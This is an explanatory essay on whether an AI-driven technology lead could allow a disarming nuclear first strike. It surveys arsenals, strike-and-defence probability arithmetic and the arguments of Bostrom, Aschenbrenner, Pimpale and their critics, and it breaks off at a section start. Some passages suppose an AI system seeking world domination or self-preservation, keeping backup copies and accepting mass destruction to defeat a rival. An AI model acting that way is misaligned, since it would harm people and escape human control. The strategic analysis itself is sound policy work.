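# Does a Technology Lead Give a Decisive First-Strike Advantage Between Advanced Powers?

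## What a first strike must achieve, and how its success is measured

In nuclear strategy, a first strike is an attack launched before a rival has attacked and meant to remove the rival's ability to retaliate. Strategists have argued since the 1940s over whether such an attack could work against a well-armed opponent. The argument has returned because new technologies, especially advanced artificial intelligence, might one day put one state far ahead of the rest. The question is whether a state with such a lead could attack another advanced, nuclear-armed state and escape serious retaliation.

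A lead in wealth or conventional military power is not enough to give a country a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies national security and AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and produces a podcast, that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior. Yet he said the United States has limited leverage over Russia on anything Russian leaders care about enough, because they can always raise the risk of nuclear escalation. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) judge in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Moscow's nuclear modernisation is partly an attempt to make up for weaker conventional forces. For a technology lead to give a decisive first-strike advantage, it would therefore have to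 take away the other side's ability to retaliate.

### Basic terms

Two books from 1946 set out the choice between targeting cities and targeting atomic forces, as Michael Gerson recounts in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013). Bernard Brodie, the editor of *The Absolute Weapon*, held that atomic bombs chiefly threatened cities and were useful because the ability to retaliate in kind could prevent war. William Borden, in *There Will Be No Time*, thought nuclear war was almost inevitable once the bomb had spread, and expected the winner to be the side that destroyed the other's atomic forces, preferably by surprise.

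Strategists now call an attack of Borden's kind, on the rival's weapons and command systems rather than its cities, a counterforce attack. One that leaves the rival unable to retaliate is a disarming strike, or in an older phrase a "splendid first strike". One that only reduces the retaliation achieves damage limitation, and how much remaining damage a leader would accept is a separate dispute.

Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Mutual assured destruction exists when each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. A large arsenal does not guarantee second-strike capability. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found deterrence theory, recalls in his foreword to Colby and Gerson that people took twelve years to understand this. It was not until 1957 that the Gaither Committee, an official American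 panel, concluded that deterrence depended on a retaliatory force that could survive an attack intended to destroy it. The committee judged that the American force of the day could not be relied on to survive such an attack.

Strategic stability is the looser term, and Gerson warns that it has never had one accepted definition. Chyba's *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* (2020) divides it into crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability means that states in a crisis do not escalate to nuclear use. They avoid doing so deliberately because each knows that devastating retaliation would follow, and they also avoid doing so by mistake, through false information or a breakdown in command. Arms-race stability means that the powers have reason to avoid cycles of building and counter-building, which are expensive and can end in forces that make striking first more attractive.

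Stability in this sense can require a state to want its enemy's weapons to be safe from attack. Schelling says that Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Senate that the United States was developing invulnerable retaliatory systems and that he was pleased the Soviets were doing the same. Some senators asked why he did not prefer a vulnerable enemy. McNamara replied that the Soviets could not possibly think of attacking unless they believed they were vulnerable to an American attack.

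### Present nuclear forces

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates each nuclear power's arsenal as of January 2026. The figures for the three largest arsenals are approximate, and those for China are the least certain.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 400, in silos | 324, in silos and mobile | 475, of which 343 in silos and 132 mobile |
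| Ballistic-missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Missiles those submarines can carry | 280 | 208 | 72 |
| Bombers with a nuclear role | 65 | 60 | 20 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | perhaps 34 |
| Usable warheads, deployed and stored | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |

A silo is a hardened underground shaft. It protects a missile against anything but a close hit, but it cannot move, and an attacker can find it in satellite photographs. Silos are tempting targets when each missile carries several independently aimed warheads. As Chyba explains, an attacker can then hope to destroy many warheads with one or two of its own. The United States has cut each of its silo missiles to a single warhead, which removes most of that advantage. Russia still has heavy silo missiles that can carry up to ten each.

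China is building silos faster than any other country. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes continuing work on three new silo fields and on more silos for older liquid-fuelled missiles. Many of the new silos may be empty. The Pentagon assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into the three fields, while the paper counts 320 launchers for that type of missile.

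Silos are easy to find, so their owners rely on being able to fire the missiles quickly. Launch on warning means retaliating after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. Russia keeps its silo and submarine missiles armed and ready to launch within minutes, and the doctrine it published in 2024 lists reliable data on a ballistic missile attack as one of the conditions for nuclear use. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. China seems to be moving the same way. According to the Pentagon, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes, and large ground radars can probably corroborate the alert. The Chinese government still says it would never use nuclear weapons first.

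Submarines depend on concealment instead. They can stay submerged on patrol for months, and navies regard them as the hardest part of the force to attack, but not all of them are at sea. Kristensen and Korda assume that two of the fourteen American boats are in long-term maintenance at any time and carry no missiles, and that one or two more may be unavailable during shorter maintenance. China's six boats now conduct near-continuous patrols, possibly with nuclear warheads aboard.

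A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile and survives by moving and hiding. Russia and China have many, but the United States has none because, according to Winter-Levy, Americans would not tolerate nuclear missiles on their highways. China's mobile force is weaker in peacetime, when the country stores the great majority of its warheads apart from the missiles. A surprise attack then would face a much less ready opponent than one after weeks of crisis, when the warheads would presumably have left storage.

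Bombers on the ground are the easiest part of a nuclear force to destroy, so during the Cold War the United States kept a fraction of its bombers in the air at all times. In 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, damaged several Russian strategic bombers with drones. Kristensen and Korda now count about 60 of these bombers, down from about 67. The attack was a counterforce success with conventional weapons, but it left Russia with nearly 1,600 warheads on land-based and submarine missiles.

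New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 a side, expired in February 2026 with no successor. (The totals in the table exceed that cap partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead and the American figure includes shorter-range bombs in Europe.) President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but the United States rejected the offer. Kristensen and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, the Russian government said it meant to stay within them anyway. Russia could in theory raise its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles and aircraft. Loading the bombers would take hours or days, the submarines months, and the land-based missiles several years.

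The expiry also ended the data exchange that let each side check the other's numbers, although Russia had already stopped supplying its data after September 2022. The numbers seem to be rising. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), writes that all three powers are upgrading their arsenals, partly by deploying more strategic weapons.

### Three ways to defeat retaliation

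Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared with Winter-Levy on 80,000 Hours, described three ways to undermine a second strike. An attacker could destroy the rival's whole arsenal before the rival fires, which requires locating every silo, submarine and mobile launcher. It could stop the launch order by disabling nuclear command and control, the sensors, communications, procedures and people that leaders rely on to decide on a launch and transmit the order. Or it could build missile defences that can intercept whatever the rival fires.

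In practice an attacker would combine a first strike with missile defence. Chyba describes how American missile defence might look to China. The United States has too few interceptors to stop a full Chinese attack, but it would need to stop only the few missiles that "leak through" an American first strike on China's forces and command systems. A defence of little use alone can therefore matter a good deal as the second stage of an attack, which is why the performance of the two stages has to be multiplied together.

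### The arithmetic

Suppose the rival has N weapons. The strike destroys each one with probability p, and the defence intercepts each survivor with probability q. A weapon gets through only if it escapes the strike, with probability 1 − p, and then escapes the defence, with probability 1 − q. The expected number of arrivals is

N(1 − p)(1 − q)

and, if the fate of each weapon is independent of all the others, the chance that none arrives is

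(1 − (1 − p)(1 − q))^N.

If N = 300, p = 0.95 and q = 0.90, the strike destroys an average of 285 of the 300 weapons, and the defence stops all but 1.5 of the 15 that survive. These values are illustrations, not estimates of any real force or defence. Together, the strike and the defence stop an average of 99.5 per cent of the arsenal, but the chance that no weapon lands is only 22 per cent. The chance that exactly one lands is 34 per cent, and the chance that two or more land is 44 per cent.

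With the same defence, the attacker must raise p from 95 per cent to about 99.8 per cent to have a 95 per cent chance that no weapons arrive. The strike would then miss, on average, half a weapon out of 300. Improving the defence instead is no easier, because with p held at 95 per cent, q would have to reach about 99.7 per cent.

A first strike must perform better to succeed against a larger arsenal. The next table keeps the performance of the strike and the defence the same as before. The first row uses an arsenal close in size to France's stockpile (about 290 warheads), the second uses China's entire stockpile, and the third uses the number of warheads Russia deploys.

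| N | Expected arrivals | Chance that none arrives | p needed for a 95% chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.5 | 22% | 99.83% |
| 620 | 3.1 | 4.5% | 99.92% |
| 1,796 | 9.0 | about 1 in 8,000 | 99.97% |

The rows are crude. Most Chinese warheads are in storage, so 620 overstates what China could fire at short notice. Some surviving weapons would malfunction, which helps the attacker. Many warheads also share a missile or a submarine, so they survive or are destroyed together. Kristensen and Korda's figures imply roughly 80 warheads on each American ballistic missile submarine. If an attacker missed one of these submarines and the attacker's defences had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each warhead it fired, eight would still arrive on average, and the chance of stopping all 80 would be about 1 in 4,600.

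Launch on warning hurts the attacker's prospects more than any of these refinements, because the strike cannot destroy a missile that has already left its silo, so p for that missile is zero. If 100 of the 300 weapons are launched before the strike lands, the attacker's missile defence faces those 100 and lets ten through on average. A high p against silos is of little use to an attacker who cannot prevent launch on warning, either by surprise or by blocking the launch order.

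Unlike the other two methods, blocking the launch order either stops every surviving weapon or stops none. If it works with probability r, the chance that nothing arrives becomes r plus (1 − r) times the earlier figure. With r at 50 per cent, the chance in the first example rises from 22 to 61 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, the attacker would need to be about 94 per cent confident of silencing the other state's whole chain of command.

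### When errors are shared

The calculation so far has treated each weapon's success or failure as independent of the others. In practice, a single error often affects many weapons. If an attacker has misunderstood how a rival hides its mobile launchers, it will probably miss most of them.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the attacker has misjudged one whole class of weapons in this way, and that the strike would then miss all 30 missiles in the class. With q at 90 per cent, the defence would stop all 30 only about 4 per cent of the time. Even if everything else in the plan worked perfectly, the chance that nothing arrives would be 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.04), or just over 90 per cent. Aiming more warheads at the silos would not raise that figure. The numbers are again illustrative, but in general, confidence in the whole attack cannot rise much above confidence in the weakest assumption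 on which a whole class depends.

Shared errors can sometimes help the attacker. If a plan works completely 95 per cent of the time and fails completely the other 5 per cent, each of the 300 targeted weapons still has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed. But the chance of a clean result, even with no missile defence, is now also 95 per cent, whereas with independent errors it would be about one in five million. In the remaining 5 per cent of cases, all 300 weapons survive. A leader therefore cannot judge how likely a clean result is, or how bad a failure would be, from the average success rate per weapon, which is the figure that tests and exercises are most likely to produce. Errors can be shared in missile defence too, since a decoy that fools an interceptor once may fool it every time.

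Published estimates offer only weak evidence of how likely a capable state is to misjudge a whole class of weapons, since governments have better intelligence than outside analysts do. When US Strategic Command disclosed its own estimate of the Russian stockpile in March 2026, Kristensen and colleagues raised theirs, almost entirely by increasing their count of shorter-range weapons. Governments have been wrong too. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes a head of Strategic Command as saying in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) includes among the open questions how many silos China will load and how many warheads each missile will carry. Besides these numbers, a disarming strike requires knowing where all the weapons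 are at the same moment.

An attacker can test parts of its plan in peacetime, for instance by following submarines, but it cannot rehearse the whole plan, so a leader would have to trust the final estimate of its success. Lalwani doubts that an American president would accept without question that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

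## The case that a large enough lead is decisive

Several writers on AI argue that a state with a large enough lead could overcome these difficulties. They think nuclear deterrence has held so far because new weapons arrived slowly, which gave rivals time to respond, and because a disarming strike would have cost more than any state could afford. AI that can do research and engineering might remove both obstacles.

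### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

The usual term for such a lead is a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 summary for a reading group, gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Its holder could form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. A world government is only one of the forms a singleton could take, according to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* A state could disarm one nuclear rival and still fall short of world domination. It could hardly dominate the world while any rival could destroy its cities, so a decisive strategic advantage has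 to include some way to deal with nuclear retaliation.

Bostrom writes about competing "projects", which may belong to a company, a state or a group of states. In his historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. How much a lead of that length matters depends on how fast the technology is improving. If two projects follow the same path six months apart and their capability doubles every two years, the leader is always about 19 per cent more capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Bostrom considers a case in which growth accelerates, so that a project that started just behind the leader is still far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

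Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objects to this in a passage he contributed to Grace's summary. He writes that new technologies usually spread because a small group with an advantage still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, and usually gains more by selling its technology than by hoarding it. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, and he thinks this unlikely. The objection applies less to a great power. The United States and China each already produce a large share of the world's output, so either would need a much smaller jump, and Christiano allows that in wartime a technology may stay within one country or coalition.

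Bostrom distinguishes having such an advantage from using it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, although the philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported a preventive war and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated one. *Superintelligent takeover*, Ben Walker's retelling of Bostrom's chapter in Dialogue Review, explains why a superintelligent system might show less restraint. People dislike staking everything on an even chance of doubling it, and states rarely risk all their territory to gain a little more. Human leaders also have to worry that a faction will turn on them halfway through, whereas a single AI system might have no factions. Another reason for restraint in the late 1940s was that an attack would have meant bombing some twenty Soviet cities.

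Of these points, only the one about reducing the harm of an attack helps much to explain why a state with human leaders would attack. Such leaders would still be cautious and have opponents at home, even if AI had designed all their weapons. But better weapons could make an attack much less harmful. Walker asks readers to imagine a country that could disarm every other without killing anyone. Its leaders would have far less reason to hold back than President Truman had.

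### Superintelligence and nuclear deterrents

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, that could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He cites the 1991 Gulf War as an example of a decisive lead of 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive. A few months might be enough if AI were improving very quickly, because one side could have far more capable systems while the other's were still roughly human-level.

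This advantage, he says, would hold "even against nuclear deterrents". Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers. Huge numbers of tiny drones could infiltrate and sabotage the rival's nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile the rival had. His strongest point is probably that these examples leave out wholly new kinds of weapon. A state builds its deterrent to survive the technology it knows about, and if the leader's research is decades ahead, only one of many possible ways around that deterrent has to work.

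The argument lacks detail. Aschenbrenner does not estimate how well any of these weapons would perform, and he concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical frictions would slow things down. His evidence on missile defence is an Iranian attack on Israel in which, he says, 99 per cent of 300 missiles were intercepted. At that rate, three of 300 nuclear warheads would get through.

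He also warns that the United States could lose its lead, because China could build power plants faster and could steal the key algorithms, or even the finished AI system, from poorly guarded American laboratories. Once it was clear that the United States would win the race, he would have it offer China a deal rather than attack. The United States would promise non-interference and a share of the benefits if China accepted limits on the technology. China would agree because it knew it had lost, and neither side would launch a first strike.

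The Gulf War shows only that a technology lead can win a conventional war, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The United States also has conventional superiority over Russia, but Russia's nuclear deterrent still protects it. Aschenbrenner's larger claim, that superintelligence would defeat the deterrent itself, therefore needs other support. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats the prospect of one state dominating through AI as serious, and predicts that rivals would sabotage any aggressive attempt at it.

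### Pimpale's scenario

The most detailed version of the argument is in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026) by Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038, when AI can do almost all low-expertise office work and most programming but need not be superintelligent. Either the United States or China is well ahead of the other. Russia appears mainly as a possible target because it has no significant AI industry. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at seven months and says it could easily reverse. He expects one country to pull away eventually because governments will guard AI secrets more closely and stronger AI speeds up its own development. He does not say how large the lead would have to be.

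In an earlier post, *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale explains why he concentrates on familiar kinds of weapon. When Bostrom was writing, some theorists expected AI to go from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks, which could have given the leader technologies otherwise decades or centuries away. Pimpale thinks present methods would take months or years to get that far, so the first dangerous weapons are likely to be ones people already foresee. His examples for a disarming strike are satellites that search for submarines and mobile launchers, more accurate missiles, and missile defences in space. All use known technology, and he argues that states have not built them on the necessary scale because they would cost too much or take too long.

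Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a shorter version of the argument, explains the economics through the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to neutralise each weapon the other side adds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must outspend the attacker ten to one. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile, the defender has the advantage. That example assumes a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale's forecast for the mid-2030s is a tenfold fall, which would make the interceptor cost the same as the missile.

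Even a tenfold fall in costs goes beyond what Pimpale's figures show. He looks at the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their budgets on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still pay the remaining 31 to 51 per cent, so their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, where Pimpale thinks large savings are possible. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, while its parts may cost a few thousand. Military products also carry extra costs for paperwork and for staff with security clearances.

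Pimpale considers a surprise strike in peacetime the most feasible attack. Most of the rival's weapons would then be in known places, so the attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea, but it would also have to destroy everything else before the rival could launch. He argues that fast-arriving weapons, combined with interference in the rival's warning and command systems, could leave its leaders too little time to launch on warning. He still expects the strike to miss something, perhaps a submarine or a handful of mobile launchers, so he considers the plan viable only if missile defence can stop whatever the survivors fire.

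Combining a first strike with missile defence allows each to fall well short of perfection, although the defence must still be very good. Suppose 100 warheads survive the strike. For a 95 per cent chance of stopping them all, the defence can let through only about one warhead in 2,000. That would be very hard for a single system to achieve, but two layers that each stopped about 97.7 per cent of the warheads reaching them would achieve it if they failed independently.

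Pimpale proposes two such layers, with lasers to help tell warheads from decoys. Interceptors in orbit would hit missiles soon after launch, before they released their warheads, and cheap ground-based interceptors would target the warheads that got through. The orbiting layer has to be enormous because only the interceptors near a launch can reach the missile in time. Pimpale assumes that stopping one missile requires 10,000 interceptors in orbit, so stopping a salvo of ten from the same place requires 100,000. He thinks a constellation this large could plausibly defend against the missiles of a submarine that the strike had missed.

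Pimpale estimates that 100,000 interceptors would cost about $20 billion, half for launching them and half for building them, against annual American defence spending of more than $800 billion. This assumes launch at $100 a kilogram and interceptors at $100,000 each. Launch now costs about $1,600 a kilogram, and on his figures an interceptor of the type planned in the 1980s would cost $0.9 million to $1.5 million in today's money. At those prices the constellation would cost roughly $250 billion to $310 billion, which a superpower could perhaps still afford over several years. The cost-exchange ratio is a bigger problem, because even at Pimpale's lower prices each further missile in the salvo would require another 10,000 interceptors, costing about $2 billion.

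Pimpale puts the breakout time, from gaining a sufficient AI lead to being able to strike, at two to five years. He says the missile defence would take three to five years to build. A two-year breakout would therefore require the leader to start building before its AI lead was large enough, or to strike with an incomplete defence.

Pimpale acknowledges other limits to his analysis. It is qualitative, because much of the information needed for a full calculation is secret, and it covers technical feasibility but not politics. He says little about the smaller nuclear powers, although a strike on the United States might also bring retaliation from Britain and France. Designing a cheap interceptor may be easier for AI than helping factories build hundreds of thousands of them, since manufacturing depends on know-how that people rarely write down. He also thinks the defence would probably fail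 against an arsenal that a first strike had not already weakened.

The most damaging admission is that a missile defence of this size would be highly visible. The strike works best against an unsuspecting rival, and this one would have watched the defence being built for years. It could keep more submarines at sea and its mobile launchers dispersed, which would deprive the attacker of most of the advantages of a peacetime attack.

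Pimpale replies that the rival could build more silos, submarines and launchers, but a leader with better AI could counter each step sooner and for less money. He doubts that a treaty would help, because the leader has no reason to sign one that benefits only the rival. Visibility could also work in the leader's favour, since a rival that saw it had no chance of surviving a nuclear war might give in without a fight.

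### Deterrents that only buy time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is more sceptical about each part of the attack. Its author thinks a large lead might make a disarming strike possible, but that success would not be certain enough to justify the risk. An attacker that had located every weapon would still have to destroy them all at once, and the rival could cheaply add decoys and camouflage. Command systems also have many backups. The author expects missile defence to be extremely expensive, with more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors needed to stop a single North Korean missile reliably and many times that number to stop a faster missile. The system would take years to build and would not stop a nuclear weapon smuggled into the country. Like Pimpale, the author still finds it plausible that a strike combined with missile defence could succeed even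 if neither would be enough alone.

The author also describes how a leading power could get around a rival's deterrent without attacking it. With overwhelming conventional forces and a much larger economy, it could demand one concession after another, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. It might also use AI to persuade the rival's elite that resistance was hopeless. This is dangerous because nobody can predict which demand would provoke a nuclear war, since that depends on domestic politics and on how the rival's leaders judge threats to their own survival.

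The pace of change matters most in the essay's argument. In its hypothetical, the United States acquires a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relies on bombers and has no nuclear submarines. Washington would have been tempted to strike before the Soviets could diversify their forces, and Moscow would have been tempted to strike before it was too late. In reality the technology came in small steps, and each side had time to protect its forces. AI might allow one state to jump years or decades ahead at once.

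Even then a deterrent would be useful for a while. As long as the leader was unsure that its strike would succeed, it would hesitate, and the rival could use the delay to make its forces harder to destroy. That would renew the leader's doubts and give the rival more time. The rival could keep this up only if its own AI was good enough to counter the leader's new weapons. According to the essay, the United States therefore probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry. Russia, which can barely compete in AI, would eventually fall too far behind. The smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm or pressure.

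The prediction about Russia relies partly on treating the Soviet collapse as proof that one state can defeat another by outgrowing and outlasting it. But the Soviet nuclear arsenal survived the collapse, and Russia still uses it to deter the United States. So economic decline may bring down a government without giving its rival a safe first strike.

### The premises behind the argument

All these versions need four premises: the lead is large, it is turned into weapons that are built and deployed, the rival cannot adapt in time, and the leader is willing to act. The authors differ in which premises they argue for and which they assume.

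| | The lead is large | It becomes fielded hardware | The rival cannot adapt in time | The leader is willing to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Argues, from the speed of AI progress | Mostly assumes | Argues, from the same speed | Argues for an AI system, less so for human leaders |
| Aschenbrenner | Argues, if American laboratories keep their secrets | Argues briefly, from robot factories | Mostly assumes | Argues for dictators; wants the United States to offer a deal |
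| Hendrycks and colleagues | Assume it is possible | Assume it is possible | Expect rivals to respond early, by sabotage | Assume rivals will fear it |
| Pimpale | Mostly assumes | Argues at length | Argues, from speed and cost | Mostly sets aside |
| *Second Strike* essay | Argues for a lead over Russia, doubts one over China | Argues that it would take years | Argues, for states without strong AI | Argues that a democracy would need near-certainty |

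The size of the lead needed depends on how much damage the leading power will accept. In a reply below the essay, its author says that a democratic United States would want to be almost certain of escaping a catastrophic response, while an authoritarian government might act on a smaller advantage. Pimpale includes willingness to use it in his definition of a decisive strategic advantage, reasoning that a weapon its owner would never use hardly counts as one.

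Pimpale also thinks technology could make leaders more willing to attack. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, and he estimates that a counterforce strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might weaken a leader's moral objection. Smaller warheads would not reduce the danger to the leader's own cities if the strike missed a submarine.

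## The case that survivable forces blunt even a large lead

The opposing view centers on the retaliation that a single missed submarine could deliver. In the Foreign Affairs essay *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) accept that AI will strengthen the economies and armed forces of the states that lead in it, but doubt that it will let one of them disarm a major nuclear rival. The attacker would have to succeed against every part of the rival's force at once, while the rival would need only a few surviving weapons to retaliate. Their argument draws on an older theory of how nuclear weapons changed war.

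### The nuclear revolution

The American political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis did much to develop the theory of the nuclear revolution. According to this theory, military superiority loses most of its value once two states each have a second-strike capability, because even a state that wins every battle can have its cities destroyed.

Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, separates deterrence from defence. A state defends itself with forces strong enough to make an attack fail, but it can deter an attack by threatening punishment even if it cannot stop the attack. Waltz therefore thought technological progress mattered less between nuclear powers than it had before. In 1906 the British battleship Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete, because its guns had greater range and firepower and the older ships would have had to fight it. A missile aimed at a city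 does not have to fight the rival's missiles, so it stays just as dangerous when the rival builds better ones.

Waltz allowed one exception, a breakthrough in missile defence. The exception ought to be wider, because an accurate missile can destroy an older one in its silo, and better sensors might expose launchers and submarines. The comparison with battleships applies only to weapons that survive until their owner fires them.

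In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Jervis argues that an all-out nuclear war would leave both sides worse off than before it, and worse off than if they had made the concessions that would have avoided it. The second comparison matters because a war can be worth fighting even if a country gains nothing from it. Britain and France gained nothing from the Second World War, but fighting still made sense because giving in to the Nazis would have been worse. A nuclear war could also do its damage within hours. Governments in a conventional war can open negotiations when their losses become intolerable, but in a nuclear war they might not have time.

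Waltz concluded that a minimal deterrent deters as well as a maximal one. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of his work, quotes him as writing that "force comparisons are irrelevant" if no state can launch a disarming attack with high confidence. Pimpale and Aschenbrenner, however, expect AI to make such an attack possible. Waltz's theory explains why survivable weapons are so valuable, but whether they will remain survivable depends on technology, so Winter-Levy and Lalwani have to argue that point separately.

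### What the attacker must do

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that submarines are designed to be hard to find, and that an attacker would have to find all of them at the same moment. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the Cold War, according to Winter-Levy, but never good enough for a disarming strike. Pimpale thinks an attacker must meet six conditions simultaneously, and finding and destroying the submarines is only one of them.

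The defender can make the attacker's job harder with simple measures. Winter-Levy and Lalwani suggest covering roads with nets, building decoy launchers and having real launchers send fewer signals. Launchers could also drive faster. In open country, doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it could have reached since the attacker last saw it. None of these measures requires AI as good as the attacker's. A defender with good AI could use it to plan deceptions, as the RAND researcher Edward Geist has argued, or to feed false information into channels that the attacker's intelligence services monitor.

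Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that nuclear weapons are simple by modern standards. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.) The first bombs contained no computers, and missiles can work with 1950s technology. The weapons are not on a network, so an attacker cannot hack them directly, although it might hack the systems that carry launch orders.

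Goldstein and Salib also consider a more desperate response, in which a weaker state could hide a stockpile in a remote part of its own territory and threaten to detonate it all if attacked, hoping the climate damage would reach the attacker. Missile defence would be useless against this because the weapons would not be launched. The threat would be hard to believe, though, since carrying it out would kill much of the state's own population. Its physical basis is also uncertain. Goldstein and Salib say only that enough detonations may trigger a nuclear winter, and Jervis expected a nuclear war to stop short of total war.

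Pimpale's argument that better AI would let a leader outpace a defender's countermeasures is most persuasive for new silos and submarines, which take years to build, and less persuasive for nets and decoys. A decoy is worth building as long as it costs less than the attacker must spend to identify or destroy it, and one that is little more than a truck carrying a tube may cost very little.

A bigger problem for Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument is that the defender has to know it is in danger. Winter-Levy partly concedes this. A rival would see a build-up of interceptors or ocean sensors, but it might not notice if the attacker simply became much better at analysing the satellite pictures and intercepted signals it already collected. Cheap countermeasures would then protect only states that had adopted them as a precaution. Winter-Levy accepts that there could be dangerous periods if the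 leading state turned AI progress into military advantage faster than its rivals adapted. He still thinks the odds favour the defender, because nuclear powers put such a high priority on making sure their forces survive.

### Acting on an untested claim

Malware meant to disable a rival's command networks shows most clearly why a first strike is hard to rehearse. Testing it on those networks might look like the start of a nuclear attack and provoke one in return. The attacker would have to test on a model instead, and since these networks are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, the model could contain errors that nobody would discover until the attack. Keeping malware inside the real networks until it was needed would also give the rival time to find it.

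A simple calculation shows how much confidence a leader would need to act on a plan that nobody had fully tested. Let G be what a successful strike would gain and L what a failed strike would cost, both compared with not attacking. If P is the chance that the whole attack succeeds, attacking is better than waiting only when P × G exceeds (1 − P) × L, or

P > L / (L + G).

If the loss from a failed strike would be 99 times the gain from a successful one, the leader must be more than 99 per cent confident of success to justify striking. The threshold falls to 90 per cent if the loss would be nine times the gain, and to 50 per cent if the two are equal.

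Doubts about the source of the estimate reduce P. Suppose an AI system estimates a 99 per cent chance of success, but the leader thinks there is one chance in ten that decoys have fooled it and the strike would fail. P is then about 89 per cent. Horowitz (2026), writing in the Texas National Security Review, uses the term "trust gaps" for periods when leaders' beliefs about a technology lag behind what it can do. In such a period, a state might have a working first-strike capability and never use it. Horowitz also notes that France, China, Britain and the United States have all said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. A leader who took that commitment seriously could hardly start a nuclear war based on an AI system's estimate.

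Waiting can be dangerous too. Jervis points out that a government can rationally start a war it expects to lose if not fighting seems even worse. If the leader who needed 99 per cent confidence comes to believe that waiting would be half as bad as a failed strike, the required confidence falls to about 50 per cent. Winter-Levy expects the fear of failure to prevail, because leaders know what nuclear war looks like, while nobody knows how bad it would be if a rival won the AI race. That may be true of most leaders, but it depends on their beliefs about AI, and the belief that losing the race means permanent subjugation is already common among people who write about AI.

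L is lower for a government that cares little about its civilians, and perhaps lower still for an AI system acting for itself. Such a system could spread its hardware over many sites, keep backup copies and rebuild after the war, so it might accept enormous destruction if that destroyed its rival. Either attacker would need less confidence than a democracy, and so a smaller technological lead. Automation could also lower L for human governments. Rulers whose factories and armies ran without people would depend less on their population and, if they were safe themselves, might be more willing to put it at risk. A defender could threaten whatever such an attacker did value, but that would be difficult if it were widely dispersed.

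### How much damage counts as failure

A first strike might destroy most of the rival's weapons but leave some, rather than succeed or fail completely as assumed so far. Strategists disagree about whether this partial success would be worth anything.

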